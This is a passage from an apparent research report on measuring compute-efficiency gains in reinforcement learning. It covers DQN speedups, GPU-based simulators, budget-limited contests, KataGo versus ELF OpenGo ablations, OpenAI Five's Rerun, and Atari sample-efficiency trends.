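Daley and Amato attribute much of DQN's running time to idle hardware. The game runs on the processor (CPU) and the network on the graphics card. DQN alternates between playing four moves and updating the network, so one of the two chips is always idle. They made playing and learning overlap by choosing moves with the older copy of the network. They also ran eight copies of the game at once and evaluated all eight screens together. On a GTX 1080, a desktop card from 2016, these changes cut a full run from 25 hours to 9, estimated by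 timing runs of a million decisions and multiplying by 50. Overlapping alone, with a single copy of the game, cut it only to 21 hours.

Three versions of DQN took 228, 25 and 9 hours to do the same amount of computation, about 3 × 10^16 FLOP. The last version is therefore 25 times as efficient as the first when measured by wall-clock time, but equally efficient when measured by FLOP. The faster program also played about as well as the original. It reached human level in 33 of the 49 games, against 29 for the original, using DeepMind's standard of 75% of a human's score above random play.

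### Simulators that run on the graphics card

Daley and Amato took the speed of the game as given. Other researchers have rewritten the game to run on the graphics card along with the network. Many use JAX, a Python library that compiles numerical programs for such chips. If the simulator and the learning algorithm are both written in JAX, the whole training loop can stay on the card. *PixelBrax* (2025), which adds screen images to the earlier simulator Brax, explains that this saves time because data no longer travel between the CPU and the graphics card at every step, and because thousands of copies of the environment can run in parallel.

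According to *EvoRL* (2025), the second reason is more important. *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains* (2025) found that a single copy of a JAX environment on a CPU was sometimes slower than the plain Python version, but 2,000 copies on a GPU took by far the least time per copy.

Brax and Nvidia's Isaac Gym brought the approach to simulated robots. Craftax did the same for the survival game Crafter, making it 250 times faster. PureJaxRL, which also puts the learning algorithm into JAX, reported a 4,000-fold speed-up. PufferLib instead provides a common interface for fast games written in C. Later, *Octax* (2025) covered arcade games and *PowerZooJax* (2026) covered electricity grids. PowerZooJax's gains were largest on tasks whose original version spent its time solving equations on the CPU. *Towards Reinforcement Learning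 for Space Robotics* (2026) describes parallel simulators that can train a robot's policy in minutes instead of days.

The speed-ups vary so widely partly because they were measured in different ways. *Assistax* (2025), a simulator of robots that help people, ran 40 million steps in about 20 minutes, compared with 8.3 hours on an older simulator. The paper calls this 25-fold gain indicative, because the two training programs also differed in other ways. *JAXenstein* (2026), a first-person maze environment, runs about six times as many steps per second as its rivals, partly because it draws small images from the start, while the others draw large ones that the learning program then shrinks.

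Karten and colleagues ran the most careful test. They had an AI coding agent translate existing games into faster versions, then compared training speed on the old and new versions using PPO (proximal policy optimization, a standard method) with the same settings. Training was 1.5 times as fast with the translated Game Boy emulator and 22,000 times as fast with the translated Pokémon battle simulator, which raised it from 681 steps per second to 15 million. The measured speedup again depends heavily on the baseline. Their simulation of a running robot was 37 times as fast as a single process of the usual simulator, but only 1.04 times as fast as Google's version for graphics cards.

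A faster simulator can explain only part of such a gain. Cutting simulation time to zero would make training ten times faster if simulation took 90% of training time, but only twice as fast if it took 50%. In their version of Pong, training became 42 times faster. But the old program could run the game at 4.5 million steps per second and train at only 0.85 million, so running the game took about a fifth of its training time. Eliminating that time would have made training only about 1.2 times faster, so most of the 42-fold gain must have come from speeding up the rest of the training loop.

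Training time is the number of steps the agent needs multiplied by the time per step. A better learning rule can reduce the number of steps or the arithmetic in each. A faster simulator reduces the time per step without changing the learning rule, so it is not algorithmic progress. Karten and colleagues checked that learning was unchanged by plotting reward against steps for both versions of each game, and the curves matched. The agent needs the same number of steps and the same network operations as before, so the efficiency factor is 1 even where training is 22,000 times faster.

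A simulator that produces the same game with fewer operations, as JAXenstein does with its small images, is a better algorithm in the ordinary sense of computer science. It is fair to credit the simulator with that saving, provided that somebody counts its operations, but this is no reason to credit the learning method. Part of the speed-up also comes from running the same operations in parallel on another chip, which is a gain in hardware use.

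Fast simulators affect learning methods indirectly. When simulation takes little time, a method that needs ten times as many steps but does little work on each can finish first. Researchers who choose methods by wall-clock time may therefore settle on one that is less efficient in frames or FLOP than their previous one. Fast simulation also makes some experiments practical for the first time. Karten and colleagues say that training to convergence on the Pokémon simulator was impractical at its earlier speed.

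It therefore makes sense to report separate factors for learning, with the simulator held fixed, and for speed, with the learning method held fixed. Forecasting what a university group can train in a day requires multiplying the two, while measuring algorithmic progress in reinforcement learning requires only the learning factor. The speed factor also matters less as networks grow, since Karten and colleagues found that with 200 million parameters the fast simulators took at most 4% of training time for single-agent tasks.

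A new simulator must also reproduce the original game. Karten and colleagues tested each trained agent in both versions and found that it scored nearly the same in each. This shows that the games match, but training in them may not produce equally good agents. In either version, agents trained in the fast Pokémon simulator won 41% of their battles against a scripted opponent, while agents trained in the original won 31%. Training the old and new methods in the same simulator is therefore safer for a benchmark.

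### What entrants did under enforced limits

A few contests have set budgets and checked that entrants kept to them. In MineRL, agents had to obtain a diamond in Minecraft, which requires a series of steps such as cutting wood and making an iron pickaxe. Each step earned points, and an agent that completed them all would score 1,571 under the 2020 rules.

In the final round in 2019, teams submitted code instead of trained agents. The organisers trained every entry from random weights on fixed machines, with limits of 8 million frames and 144 hours. They changed the game's textures and controls, cut off network access, and deleted any file over 4 megabytes to keep out pretrained networks. Milani and colleagues found the numerical limits easy to enforce, but the ban on hand-coded Minecraft knowledge was much harder, and a committee spent many hours reading code. The top nine teams all simplified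 the action set, for example by removing actions that human experts almost never used.

For 2020 the organisers replaced the named actions and inventory items with vectors of 64 unlabelled numbers, and they reduced the time limit to four days on one P100, an older Nvidia card. Guss and colleagues say that the unlabelled vectors completely stopped teams from shaping the actions by hand. Several teams instead used an algorithm to group the recorded human actions into clusters, and their agents chose among the clusters.

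No team found a diamond in either year. The average final score of the top nine fell from 25.8 in 2019 to 16.4 in 2020, although the best score rose from 61.6 to 72.5. The 2020 task was harder, so the lower average does not show that methods got worse. For the same reason, we can learn almost nothing about the rate of progress from the two years' results, even though the frame budget and the target, a diamond, stayed the same. To measure that rate, the organisers would have had to rerun the 2019 winners under the 2020 rules.

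The NeurIPS 2020 Procgen contest used 16 public video games and four hidden ones, all with randomly generated levels. It limited entrants to 8 million steps and two hours on one V100 (Mohanty, Kolobov and colleagues, 2021, *Measuring Sample Efficiency and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks*). Finishing within two hours required 1,100 frames per second, compared with 23 under MineRL's four-day limit, so entrants also had to make training fast. One entrant rebuilt his learning algorithm to run in parallel because the original was too slow. Others found that networks with memory took too long, or that extra learning tasks left time for too few training steps. Some of these ideas might have won if the contest had limited only steps.

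The contest also showed how much tuning can raise scores within a fixed budget. The organisers' baseline, plain PPO, scored 0.37 on a scale where 1 is roughly the best possible. A team from Microsoft kept the PPO algorithm but searched widely for better settings, including the size of the network, and reached 0.67. The winner used a newer algorithm and scored 0.77, so the Microsoft team achieved three-quarters of the winner's gain over the baseline without a new learning algorithm. Its search ran on Microsoft's cloud, outside the two-hour limit. The contest's 4,805 submissions produced over 172,000 trained networks. The final score was the best of three trials, which favours erratic methods over steady ones.

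MLPerf's Go task is designed to compare computer systems rather than algorithms. In its main division, entrants must use a method equivalent to a reference program, and they compete on the time it takes to reach a target. The target is for Minigo to predict 40% of professional players' moves on a 9 × 9 board. Results from this division can therefore improve a great deal without any algorithmic progress. Mattson and colleagues found that the amount of training Minigo needed to reach the target varied considerably between runs, even when they fixed the random seed (the number that determines a program's random choices), so one timed run is weak evidence. The target is also an imperfect measure of playing strength, since predicting professionals' moves is a different task from beating them.

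### A model milestone

A compute-limited milestone can borrow from all three contests. DQN is a good agent to match because its compute and its scores are both on record. The following version asks for a hundredfold saving:

| Element | Specification |
|---|---|
| Claim | By 31 December 2028, an agent matches DQN's 2015 results on the same 49 Atari games with one-hundredth of the compute |
| Target | A median human-normalised score of at least 93.5%, and at least 75% in 29 or more games |
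| Test | The final network plays 30 episodes per game, with 5% random actions and at most 19 million FLOP per decision |
| Budget | 3 × 10^14 FLOP per game for all network operations in training, and at most 200 million frames |
| Simulator | The standard Atari emulator; entrants report its core-hours separately |
| Prior data | None: random initial weights, no demonstrations, no pretrained networks |
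| Tuning | One group of settings for all 49 games; entrants disclose the compute they spent finding it |
| Runs | Five per game, with random seeds that the verifier picks; all five count |
| Verifier | An independent group trains the agent from source code, offline, and publishes the code, the operation count and the learning curves |

The human-normalised score puts random play at 0% and a reference human at 100%. The median of DQN's 49 scores in Daley and Amato's table is 93.5%. A mean would be a poor target because a single game can dominate it. Daley and Amato's agent scored 10,848% in Video Pinball, which alone adds 221 points to a 49-game mean. However, an agent could fail 24 games completely and still reach a median target. Requiring human level in 29 games, the same number in which DQN reached it, mostly fixes this problem.

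Daley and Amato tested each agent 200 times during training and reported the best result. The milestone uses the final network instead, so that a lucky result in one of many tests can't decide the outcome. It also requires five runs because one is too few. Daley and Amato's rerun of essentially the same method had a median of 99.7%, six points above the original result, and both figures come from a single run per game.

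The limit of 19 million FLOP per decision is the compute needed for one pass through DQN's network, and it prevents an agent from relying on search to raise its score during the test. The training budget covers search, practice play and any model of the game that the agent learns. The cap on frames stops an entrant from using more experience than DQN had in place of computation. If an agent divided its compute between playing and learning as DQN did, the training budget would run out after about 500,000 decisions, or nine hours of play, per game.

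The hundredfold saving is a choice, and past reductions in the amount of experience agents need are only a rough guide to how hard it would be to achieve. Dorner found that the number of frames needed to match DQN halved about every 11 months, which would give a factor of 100 in about six years. But an agent can use fewer frames by doing more arithmetic on each one, so compute may have fallen more slowly. If an entry exceeds the budget, the verifier should still record how much compute it needed to reach the target. An entry that needed 5 × 10^14 FLOP would miss the milestone but still establish an efficiency factor of about 60.

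The rule on tuning is the weakest, because verifiers cannot see runs that an entrant does not disclose, and researchers have been adjusting methods to these games for over a decade. Entrants could at least do their own tuning on the eight games that are in the current standard set of 57 but not in DeepMind's 49.

It is feasible for the verifier to retrain an entry, which takes 245 runs (five on each of 49 games). At the speed of Daley and Amato's program, an entry with DQN's balance of playing and learning would take about 22 hours for all 245 runs on a single GTX 1080. An entry that used all 200 million frames in every run would take about three months on the same card, but the verifier could divide the runs among several machines.

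## What did retraining Go and Dota 2 agents on less compute show?

In Go, DeepMind's AlphaZero matched its predecessor, AlphaGo Zero, with about an eighth of the compute. KataGo, a later program, beat a replica of AlphaZero that had used about fifty times as much compute. In Dota 2, a team video game, OpenAI retrained its champion agent with about a fifth of the original compute. KataGo is the most informative case because its creator removed the new techniques one at a time and measured how much compute each had saved. OpenAI's result is weaker evidence about learning methods because much of the saving probably came from training a finished design instead of one that was still changing.

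### How AlphaZero learns

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) introduced AlphaZero, a single design for Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess). Its neural network takes a position and outputs a probability for each move (the policy) and a number between −1 and 1 that estimates the result of the game (the value). The program then improves on these estimates by searching. Each simulation starts at the current position and follows promising moves until it reaches a position not yet in the search tree. The network evaluates that position, and the program adds it to the tree.

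At every step the search has to weigh moves that have done well so far against moves it has barely tried. Wu (2020), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, gives the rule that KataGo uses, which closely follows AlphaZero's. The search picks the move with the highest value of

V + 1.1 × P × √(total visits) / (1 + N)

Here V is the average value of the positions found after that move, P is the network's probability for it, and N is the number of times the search has tried it. The total counts visits to all moves from the same position. A move with a high P and a low N gets a large bonus, which shrinks as N grows.

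After 800 simulations, AlphaZero chooses its move according to how often the search visited each one. The visit shares, π, are usually a better guide than the network's own probabilities, p, so they can serve as a target for training. The result of the game, z, is the target for the value, v. Training adjusts the network's parameters θ to reduce

(z − v)² − Σ π log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term penalises wrong predictions of the result, the second penalises a policy that differs from the search, and the third keeps the parameters small. A better network makes the search stronger, which provides better targets for the next round of training.

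Most of the compute for training a Go agent goes into playing games. Silver and colleagues used 5,000 of Google's first-generation TPUs to generate games and only 64 second-generation ones to update the network. DQN, by contrast, used 97% of its compute for learning. At 800 simulations per move, a 150-move Go game takes up to 120,000 network evaluations but produces only one win or loss for training the value estimate. Several of the ways KataGo reduces compute involve learning more from each game.

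### From AlphaGo Zero to AlphaZero

AlphaGo Zero, also from 2017, had already reached superhuman strength at Go without training on human games. AlphaZero was a more general version that could play other games too. A Go position remains equivalent when rotated or reflected, so AlphaGo Zero turned each training position into eight. AlphaZero did not do this because chess lacks that symmetry. AlphaGo Zero also used a new network to generate games only after that network had won 55% of its games against the previous best, whereas AlphaZero always used its latest network.

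Hernandez and Brown derived their eightfold gain from two numbers. An earlier OpenAI estimate put AlphaZero's total training compute at 4.4 times less than AlphaGo Zero's. AlphaZero also reached AlphaGo Zero's strength after 390,000 of its 700,000 training steps, so

4.4 × 700,000 / 390,000 = 7.9

which they round to 8. The calculation assumes that each step took the same amount of compute. That is reasonable for a network of constant size.

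It is less clear whether both numbers refer to the same version of AlphaGo Zero. The version on Silver and colleagues' chart had a 20-block network and three days of training, and AlphaZero beat it by 60 games to 40. DeepMind also trained AlphaGo Zero for much longer, and Hernandez and Brown don't say which run the 4.4 refers to. If it was the longer run, they divided the compute of a stronger agent by the compute needed to match a weaker one, so their result of 8 is too high.

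The one-year interval is also doubtful. AlphaGo Zero's paper came out in October 2017 and AlphaZero's final paper in December 2018, but the AlphaZero preprint had already reported the 60–40 win in December 2017. If the interval ends at the preprint, the three doublings took less than 20 days each instead of four months. Neither figure is a good estimate of the rate of progress, because DeepMind produced both programs and may well have worked on them at the same time.

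Silver and colleagues did not test the changes separately, so nobody has established which of them saved compute. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that AlphaZero was slightly stronger than AlphaGo Zero even though it did not exploit the symmetries of Go. Dropping the 55% test may have helped by putting improvements to use sooner. But KataGo was far more efficient than other AlphaZero-style programs, and it kept a lighter version of that test, in which a new network had to win at least half of 200 games.

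### KataGo against ELF OpenGo

ELF OpenGo, Facebook's replication of AlphaZero, trained on 2,000 V100 graphics cards for 13 to 14 days, or about 74 GPU-years. KataGo trained on about 27 V100s for 19 days, or 1.4 GPU-years, about one-fiftieth as much compute. Facebook had published ELF's code and its trained network, so Wu could play the two programs against each other.

GPU time depends partly on how fully a program uses its GPUs, so Wu also estimated the compute used in self-play from the number of network evaluations. The compute per evaluation is roughly proportional to b × c² for a network with b blocks and c channels, because each block contains two convolutions, and each convolution computes c outputs at every point on the board from c inputs at each point of the surrounding 3 × 3 patch. For the largest network, with 20 blocks and 256 channels, the convolutions in the blocks take about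 1.7 × 10^10 FLOP per evaluation of a full-size board.

Wu counted KataGo's evaluations from its own records. For ELF, he multiplied its average game length by 1,600 simulations per move and subtracted 20% for positions ELF had already evaluated and stored. This measure also gives a factor of about 50. Wu calls it crude, and it leaves out the compute for updating the network. But it agrees with the ratio of GPU-years, so a difference in how busy the chips were can't explain much of the gap.

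Wu tested KataGo against ELF in three matches of 400 games on a single V100. KataGo won 239 games when both programs ran 1,600 simulations per move. It won 246 when both had nine seconds per move, enough for ELF to run 16,000 simulations. It won 254 at 7.5 seconds per move, with ELF running faster because it evaluated more positions at once. These results correspond to leads of 69, 81 and 96 Elo, give or take about 36, so KataGo was at least ELF's equal when both had the same number of simulations and when both had the same time.

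For ELF, Wu's chart shows only the final network, so we can't tell how close ELF had come to that strength with less training. If its progress had slowed near the end, as AlexNet's did, a slightly lower target would give a smaller factor.

KataGo also had at least one serious weakness, despite winning matches. On the blog of Jane Street, the trading firm where he worked, Wu describes a Go problem from a 1713 collection that KataGo and all earlier programs almost completely failed to analyze correctly. He had to train KataGo for another week on the same 28 cards, mostly on positions from that problem, before it could analyze the problem well. That week used more than a third as much GPU time as the 19-day run.

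Leela Zero, an online project that spread its training over several years, provides a second comparison. KataGo was about ten times as efficient, but estimates of Leela Zero's compute are very uncertain. Wu did not count the compute behind the games that Leela Zero took from ELF, which makes it look too efficient. Its final network had 40 blocks, and his ratings gave every program the same number of simulations regardless of how much compute each one used, which also favours Leela Zero. Bugs slowed the first 10 to 15% of its training, which makes it look less efficient.

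### How KataGo saved compute

Playout cap randomization deals with a conflict between training the policy and training the value. The value learns from one result per game, so it benefits from many quick games. The policy learns from the search, so it benefits from long searches. KataGo therefore made a full search on a random quarter of its moves, at first up to 600 positions, and a quick search of 100 on the rest. Only the full searches became training examples for the policy. The average is 0.25 × 600 + 0.75 × 100 = 225 positions per move, so with the same compute KataGo could play about 2.7 times as many games as with 600 positions on every move, while getting only a third fewer policy examples.

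Forced playouts help the search discover good moves that the network underrates. AlphaZero adds random noise to the network's probabilities at the start of a search so that it sometimes tries unlikely moves, but the search drops a move that looks bad at first. KataGo gives each move it tries at least √(2 × P × total simulations) simulations, where P is the network's probability for that move. If P is 1% and the search runs 600 simulations, the minimum is three or four. Most of these moves are bad, and AlphaZero's method would train the network to give them higher probabilities. KataGo avoids this by subtracting the forced simulations from the policy target unless the search found the move to be good, a step Wu calls policy target pruning.

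KataGo adds global pooling to its network, which computes the average and maximum of some channels over the whole board at a few places and feeds them back to every point. A convolution combines information only from neighbouring points, so without pooling, information needs many layers to cross a Go board. Pooling helps with ko fights, in which a capture in one corner can depend on a threat in another.

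KataGo also learns from additional targets: the final score, the owner of each point on the board at the end of the game, and the opponent's next move, which is already in the program's records. If a player loses because it misjudged one corner, the ownership target shows where the mistake was, which the loss alone doesn't, so the network needs fewer games to correct the error.

The last group of changes gives the network facts about Go that AlphaZero had to learn. These include how many empty points surround a group of stones, which groups are completely safe, and which stones the opponent can capture in a ladder, a long forced sequence. Two small rules also shorten the end of the game.

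KataGo also benefited from ordinary debugging. Wu had published results from a one-week run a few months before the 19-day run. According to Jane Street's blog, after major bug fixes and minor optimisations, the 19-day run surpassed the one-week run in barely more than three days, on slightly less hardware. That is roughly a twofold gain in efficiency.

### What the ablations explain

Wu measured the savings with ablations, which are training runs that leave out one component. Each run lasted about two days. He compared their strength after 2.5 billion network evaluations, counted at the cost of the largest network, which is about 4 × 10^19 FLOP. He also estimated how much longer each reduced version had to train to reach a given strength than the full version did:

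| Removed component | Elo | Factor |
|---|---|---|
| None (full KataGo) | 1329 | 1.00 |
| Playout cap randomization | 1242 | 1.37 |
| Forced playouts and policy target pruning | 1276 | 1.25 |
| Global pooling | 1153 | 1.60 |
| Prediction of the opponent's reply | 1255 | 1.30 |
| Ownership and score targets | 1139 | 1.65 |
| Go-specific features and rules | 1168 | 1.55 |

The table's Elo column is a fixed-budget measure, and its last column is a fixed-target measure. Together they imply that a tenfold increase in compute added roughly 550 to 870 Elo at this stage, somewhat more than the 500 Jones found in Hex.

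The six factors multiply to 9.1. The first four come from techniques that Wu considers general and multiply to about 3.6. The other two, which he calls domain-specific, multiply to about 2.6. He adds that predicting the parts of a result as well as the result itself, as the ownership and score targets do, could be useful elsewhere.

The ablations account for a factor of 9.1 (3.2 doublings) out of a total gain of a factor of 50 (5.6 doublings). This is a little over half of the gain in doublings and leaves a factor of 5.5 unexplained.

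Wu thinks that 9.1 is too low because the ablations stopped after two days, while global pooling, forced playouts and predicting the opponent's reply made little difference early in training and more later. If each of the six factors were a third larger over the full 19 days, their product would be about 50, which would close the gap.

Removing one component at a time can also understate the total effect when components serve similar purposes. Playout cap randomization and the ownership targets both make up for the shortage of game results. If one is missing, the other may partly compensate, so neither ablation measures how badly the program would do without both. Removing components one at a time can also overstate the total if two of them only work well together.

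Some compute savings don't appear in the table because every ablation kept them. KataGo started with a network of 6 blocks and 96 channels, which needs about one twenty-fourth as much compute per evaluation as the largest network, and switched to the largest only after a week. The smaller networks produced 140 million of its 241 million training examples. If every example took the same amount of search, generating all of them with the largest network would have taken about 1.7 times as much compute.

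ELF's settings may explain another part of the remainder. ELF ran 1,600 simulations per move in training, compared with 800 for AlphaZero in Go and an average of 225, later 400, for KataGo. Wu tested fixed limits only up to 600, so the ablations don't show how much compute ELF could have saved with shorter searches. The *MiniZero* tests on Othello suggest that the saving could be large, since a variant with two simulations per move performed about as well as one with the standard 200 in equal time. To the extent that ELF's searches were longer than necessary, the factor of 50 reflects the settings of one replication as well as progress beyond AlphaZero.

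Wu also mentions differences in infrastructure. Spreading a run over thousands of GPUs causes delays, so some games come from outdated networks. He lacked the resources to reproduce ELF's set-up and check this. These explanations overlap, and together they could easily account for more than a factor of 5.5.

Converting the factor of 50 into a rate of progress requires a date for the old method. If we treat ELF as equivalent to AlphaZero as DeepMind described it in December 2017, and date KataGo's run to June 2019, efficiency doubled about every three months. If AlphaZero was more efficient than ELF, its replica, progress was slower. Wu planned a third major run and had already found that training more often on positions where the network's policy and the search disagreed most gave another mild improvement, which the run would include.

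### OpenAI Five and surgery

Dota 2 is a game between two teams of five players, each controlling a character called a hero. Each team sees only the part of the map near its own units. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes OpenAI Five, an agent that makes about 20,000 decisions in a match lasting about 45 minutes. It learned through self-play with PPO, the standard method used as the baseline in the Procgen contest. Unlike AlphaZero, it did not search ahead. It played a restricted version of the game, with 17 of the 117 heroes and without a few items. In April 2019 it beat OG, the reigning world champions, two games to none.

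The team trained OpenAI Five over ten months without restarting from scratch, although both the game and the agent kept changing. Valve, the game's publisher, released updates, and the team switched training to major new versions in August, December and April. OpenAI also added items, actions and observations, and in August 2018 enlarged the network from 44 million to 157 million parameters. Berner and colleagues used a method they call "surgery" to carry the agent through these changes.

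Surgery is meant to change the network without changing how it plays. If programmers add ten neurons to a layer, for example, they give random weights to the connections leading into the new neurons and zero weights to those leading out. The rest of the network then computes exactly what it did before, and training can change the zero weights if the new neurons are useful. The same method works for a new observation, whose connections start at zero.

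Some changes did not allow an exact match. When OpenAI doubled the network's memory from 2,048 to 4,096 units, it used small random weights because zero weights would have left the new units permanently identical to one another. OpenAI also phased in new actions. For example, a hand-written rule originally decided when to buy a dead hero back into the game. The agent was worse at this than the rule at first, and an abrupt switch would have made it adapt its whole strategy to games full of bad purchases. OpenAI slowly raised the share of training games with the new action from zero to 100% to avoid this.

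OpenAI performed more than twenty successful surgeries. Training from scratch takes about two months, so restarting after each one would have lengthened the project from 10 months to 40, although Berner and colleagues say they would have made fewer changes in that case. Surgery let the team switch to a new version of the game eight days before the match against OG.

### What Rerun did with a fifth of the compute

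After the match, the team trained a second agent from scratch, called Rerun, using only the final design and the final version of the game. Berner and colleagues give the compute in petaflop/s-days, each of which is 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP:

| | Petaflop/s-days | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Five when it beat OG | 770 ± 50 | 6.7 × 10^22 |
| OpenAI Five at the end of training | 820 ± 50 | 7.1 × 10^22 |
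| Rerun | 150 ± 5 | 1.3 × 10^22 |

Hernandez and Brown's fivefold gain for Dota 2 comes from dividing the 770 petaflop/s-days used to train an earlier version of OpenAI Five by the 150 used to train Rerun, which gives 5.1. Rerun won over 98% of its games against the final version of OpenAI Five, which took 5.5 times as much compute to train as Rerun.

The factor must be even larger at equal strength, because an agent that wins 98% of its games is much stronger than its opponent. On OpenAI's rating scale, a lead of 8.3 points means winning about 80% of games, so 98% corresponds to a lead of about 20 points. Rerun's rating rose by 26 points between its 20th and 42nd days of training, so it probably matched OpenAI Five's strength weeks before its training ended. Hernandez and Brown corrected for this kind of difference with AlphaZero but not with Rerun.

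The compute figures cover only the updates to the network, which accounted for about 30% of the cost of a run. Running the network to choose moves took another 30%, running the game took 30%, and overheads took the rest. The ratio of total costs could be different, since OpenAI Five at times reused each piece of experience up to 2.7 times and Rerun hardly reused any. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* also reports that when Rerun's agents could buy every item from the beginning, one item, the Divine Rapier, made their performance decline, and training recovered only after the team banned it. If the 150 petaflop/s-days leave out this failed attempt, Rerun used more compute than the table suggests.

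Rerun used the same learning algorithm as OpenAI Five, but it had the advantage that the team now knew what to train. OpenAI Five had spent its first two months with a much smaller network and ten months on versions of the game that kept changing. The team had also run many experiments with settings during its training and reversed some of them. For Rerun, the team planned changes to just four settings in advance. Surgery may also have held OpenAI Five back, since OpenAI Five levelled off at a lower skill than Rerun reached. Berner and colleagues say they could not have trained Rerun without the lessons of the longer run.

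The factor of five also depends on the convention of counting only the final training run. Because of surgery, OpenAI Five's final run includes most of its development. If the team had discarded the agent after five months and started again, the count would have excluded those five months and the efficiency factor would have been smaller, even though the total compute would have been the same. The figure for AlexNet, by contrast, covers one run of the finished design and excludes the experiments that led to it.

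For these reasons, the Dota 2 result is a poor guide to how fast a field improves. In image recognition, many groups improved on one another's finished networks over seven years. OpenAI removed the detours from its own project, and it could not have found the same kind of savings by repeating Rerun. Hernandez and Brown similarly warn that part of the extra compute was due to the changing game. They mention changes to the game's balance about every two weeks, but Berner and colleagues give that frequency for surgeries of all kinds and include only three new versions of the game in their list of major changes.

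The sources also give different intervals between the match against OG and Rerun. Hernandez and Brown's paper gives two months, while OpenAI's blog post about the same research gives three. The main text of Berner and colleagues' paper has Rerun ending on 12 June 2019, but an appendix has 12 July. The July date must be right, because training began on 18 May and took about two months. Rerun therefore ended 90 days after the match on 13 April, which fits the blog post's figure. The two-month figure matches the length of Rerun's training.

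A fivefold gain over 90 days implies a doubling time of 39 days, instead of the 25 days that Hernandez and Brown report. Measuring from the start of one run to the start of the other (322 days) gives a doubling time of 139 days.

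## What has Atari shown under limits on experience and on hardware?

The Go and Dota 2 results each compare two or three agents, but researchers have published dozens of agents for Atari video games over more than a decade, most of them trained under one of two standard limits on experience. Agents now need far fewer frames to reach a given score, and a desktop computer can train a strong one overnight. Neither trend directly measures how much less computation agents need. Two well-known agents needed at most a tenth of the experience, but a count of their operations suggests that they saved little or no compute.

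### The games and their two limits

The Arcade Learning Environment, released in 2013, lets an agent play Atari 2600 games. The standard set has 57 games. The agent sees the screen, usually shrunk to 84 × 84 pixels, and chooses among up to 18 joystick actions. The console shows 60 frames a second, but one copy of the emulator can produce more than 6,000.

The human reference scores come from professional games testers who had about two hours of practice on each game. Fan (2021), in *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari*, argues that these scores understate what people can do. Dorner cites a median human-normalised score of 4,400% for human world records, so an agent that scores 100% is far below the best human players.

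The older limit, used by DQN, is 200 million frames per game. That is 50 million interactions, or decisions, and would take 38.5 days at the console's normal speed. The newer limit, Atari 100k, is 100,000 interactions, or 400,000 frames, which is a little under two hours of play. Researchers usually apply it to a set of 26 games. The older limit allows 500 times as much play as the newer one. Comparing 200 million frames directly with 100,000 interactions gives a misleading factor of 2,000, because each interaction covers four frames.

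Both limits are still in use. *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (2026) trains agents for 200 million frames on ten hard games, and *From Observations to Events* (2026) tests its agents on Atari 100k. Neither limit restricts how much computation an agent may use on each frame.

### How fast did agents learn to use fewer frames?

Dorner made the most systematic study of the trend. He collected training curves from published papers and read off how many frames each agent needed to reach a given median score on the 57 games. For each paper's date, he recorded the fewest frames any agent had needed by then, and fitted an exponential curve to these minimums. A paper that set no record still counted as a data point, so long periods without improvement lengthened the estimated doubling time.

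He used four agents as targets: DQN and three successors that improved on it between 2015 and 2017. He also tried fitting only the dates on which the record changed, and fitting the record as a continuous line up to August 2020:

| Target to match | Main estimate (months) | Record changes only | Continuous line |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 10.8 | 8.2 | 12.2 |
| Double DQN | 9.9 | 6.5 | 12.8 |
| Dueling DQN | 15.4 | 14.0 | 17.0 |
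| C51 | 17.8 | 1.2 | 42.6 |

For the first three targets, the choice of fit changes the doubling time by at most a factor of two. For C51, the factor is 35, because the record at that level changed only once in three years. The two stronger targets also have longer doubling times in the main estimate, whereas Erdil and Besiroglu found the reverse in image recognition.

Dorner found that sample efficiency improved little in 2016, then rapidly in 2017 after C51 introduced the idea of predicting the whole distribution of possible rewards instead of the average. Other researchers quickly refined that idea and combined it with earlier ones. The 2018 record for sample efficiency on the full set of games still stood when he wrote in 2020.

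Meanwhile, the most ambitious projects were using more frames. Between 2015 and 2020, the largest amount of experience per game rose 450-fold, from 200 million frames to 90 billion, doubling about every seven months. At normal speed, 90 billion frames would take 47.6 years to play. Agent57, DeepMind's 2020 agent, was the first to beat the human reference in all 57 games. Schmidt and Schmied (2021), in *Fast and Data-Efficient Training of Rainbow*, report that it needed 78 billion frames to beat the reference in the last game, a skiing game. Fan puts Agent57's experience at 100 billion frames and points out that no person could have played that much to set a record, because the games had not existed long enough.

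Dorner also found that the best median score doubled every 12 months when researchers could use any number of frames, and every 23 months when they were limited to 200 million. He takes this to mean that extra experience produced roughly half of the progress, and better algorithms and extra compute produced the other half. Both trend lines rest on only a few points, and he calls their slopes fairly uncertain.

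The 23-month figure is close to a fixed-budget measure, but the budget is in frames. An agent can score higher by using a larger network or learning more times from each frame, without using compute more efficiently. Dorner thinks this effect was modest for the agents behind his sample-efficiency estimates. Most were versions of DQN with same-sized networks, and their changes usually added far less computation per sample than the 32-fold increase in one of the agents discussed below.

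He repeated the analysis on continuous control, where the agent moves the joints of a simulated robot. On tasks that gave the agent the exact positions and speeds of the joints, sample efficiency doubled every 5 to 24 months, with an average of 11. On tasks that gave it only images, sample efficiency doubled every 4 to 9 months, with an average of 5. The doubling time again depended heavily on the target score. For Hopper, a one-legged robot, it was 24 months for a score of 1,000 and 8 months for a score of 3,000.

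The image-based results are the least reliable. Their common benchmark dates only from 2018, and some of the agents compared were explicitly designed for sample efficiency. Dorner notes that naively extrapolating the trend would soon imply that a robot could learn to walk from a single sample.

The study relies on other people's training curves, which limits it in several ways. Random fluctuations can push a curve past the target early, and some plots were too coarse to read exactly. The published curves also rarely reached the scores reported in the papers. This shortfall was larger for DQN than for almost any other agent, which may exaggerate the progress made since DQN. Dorner also chose popular benchmarks, where progress is probably faster than elsewhere, and he found no robotics benchmark with enough results to track.

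He also could not tune the older agents to learn from less experience. Their designers had mostly aimed for high final scores, so the agents' training curves may greatly understate how quickly the same methods could have learned. Two groups tested this with Rainbow, and both found that it could learn faster than its original training curve suggested.

### Why more updates save frames

Rainbow is a 2017 agent that combines DQN with six later improvements. Like DQN, it learns from random samples of its stored experiences, a method called replay. By default it also keeps DQN's schedule of one update for every four interactions, but it can update more often if frames are scarce and computation is plentiful.

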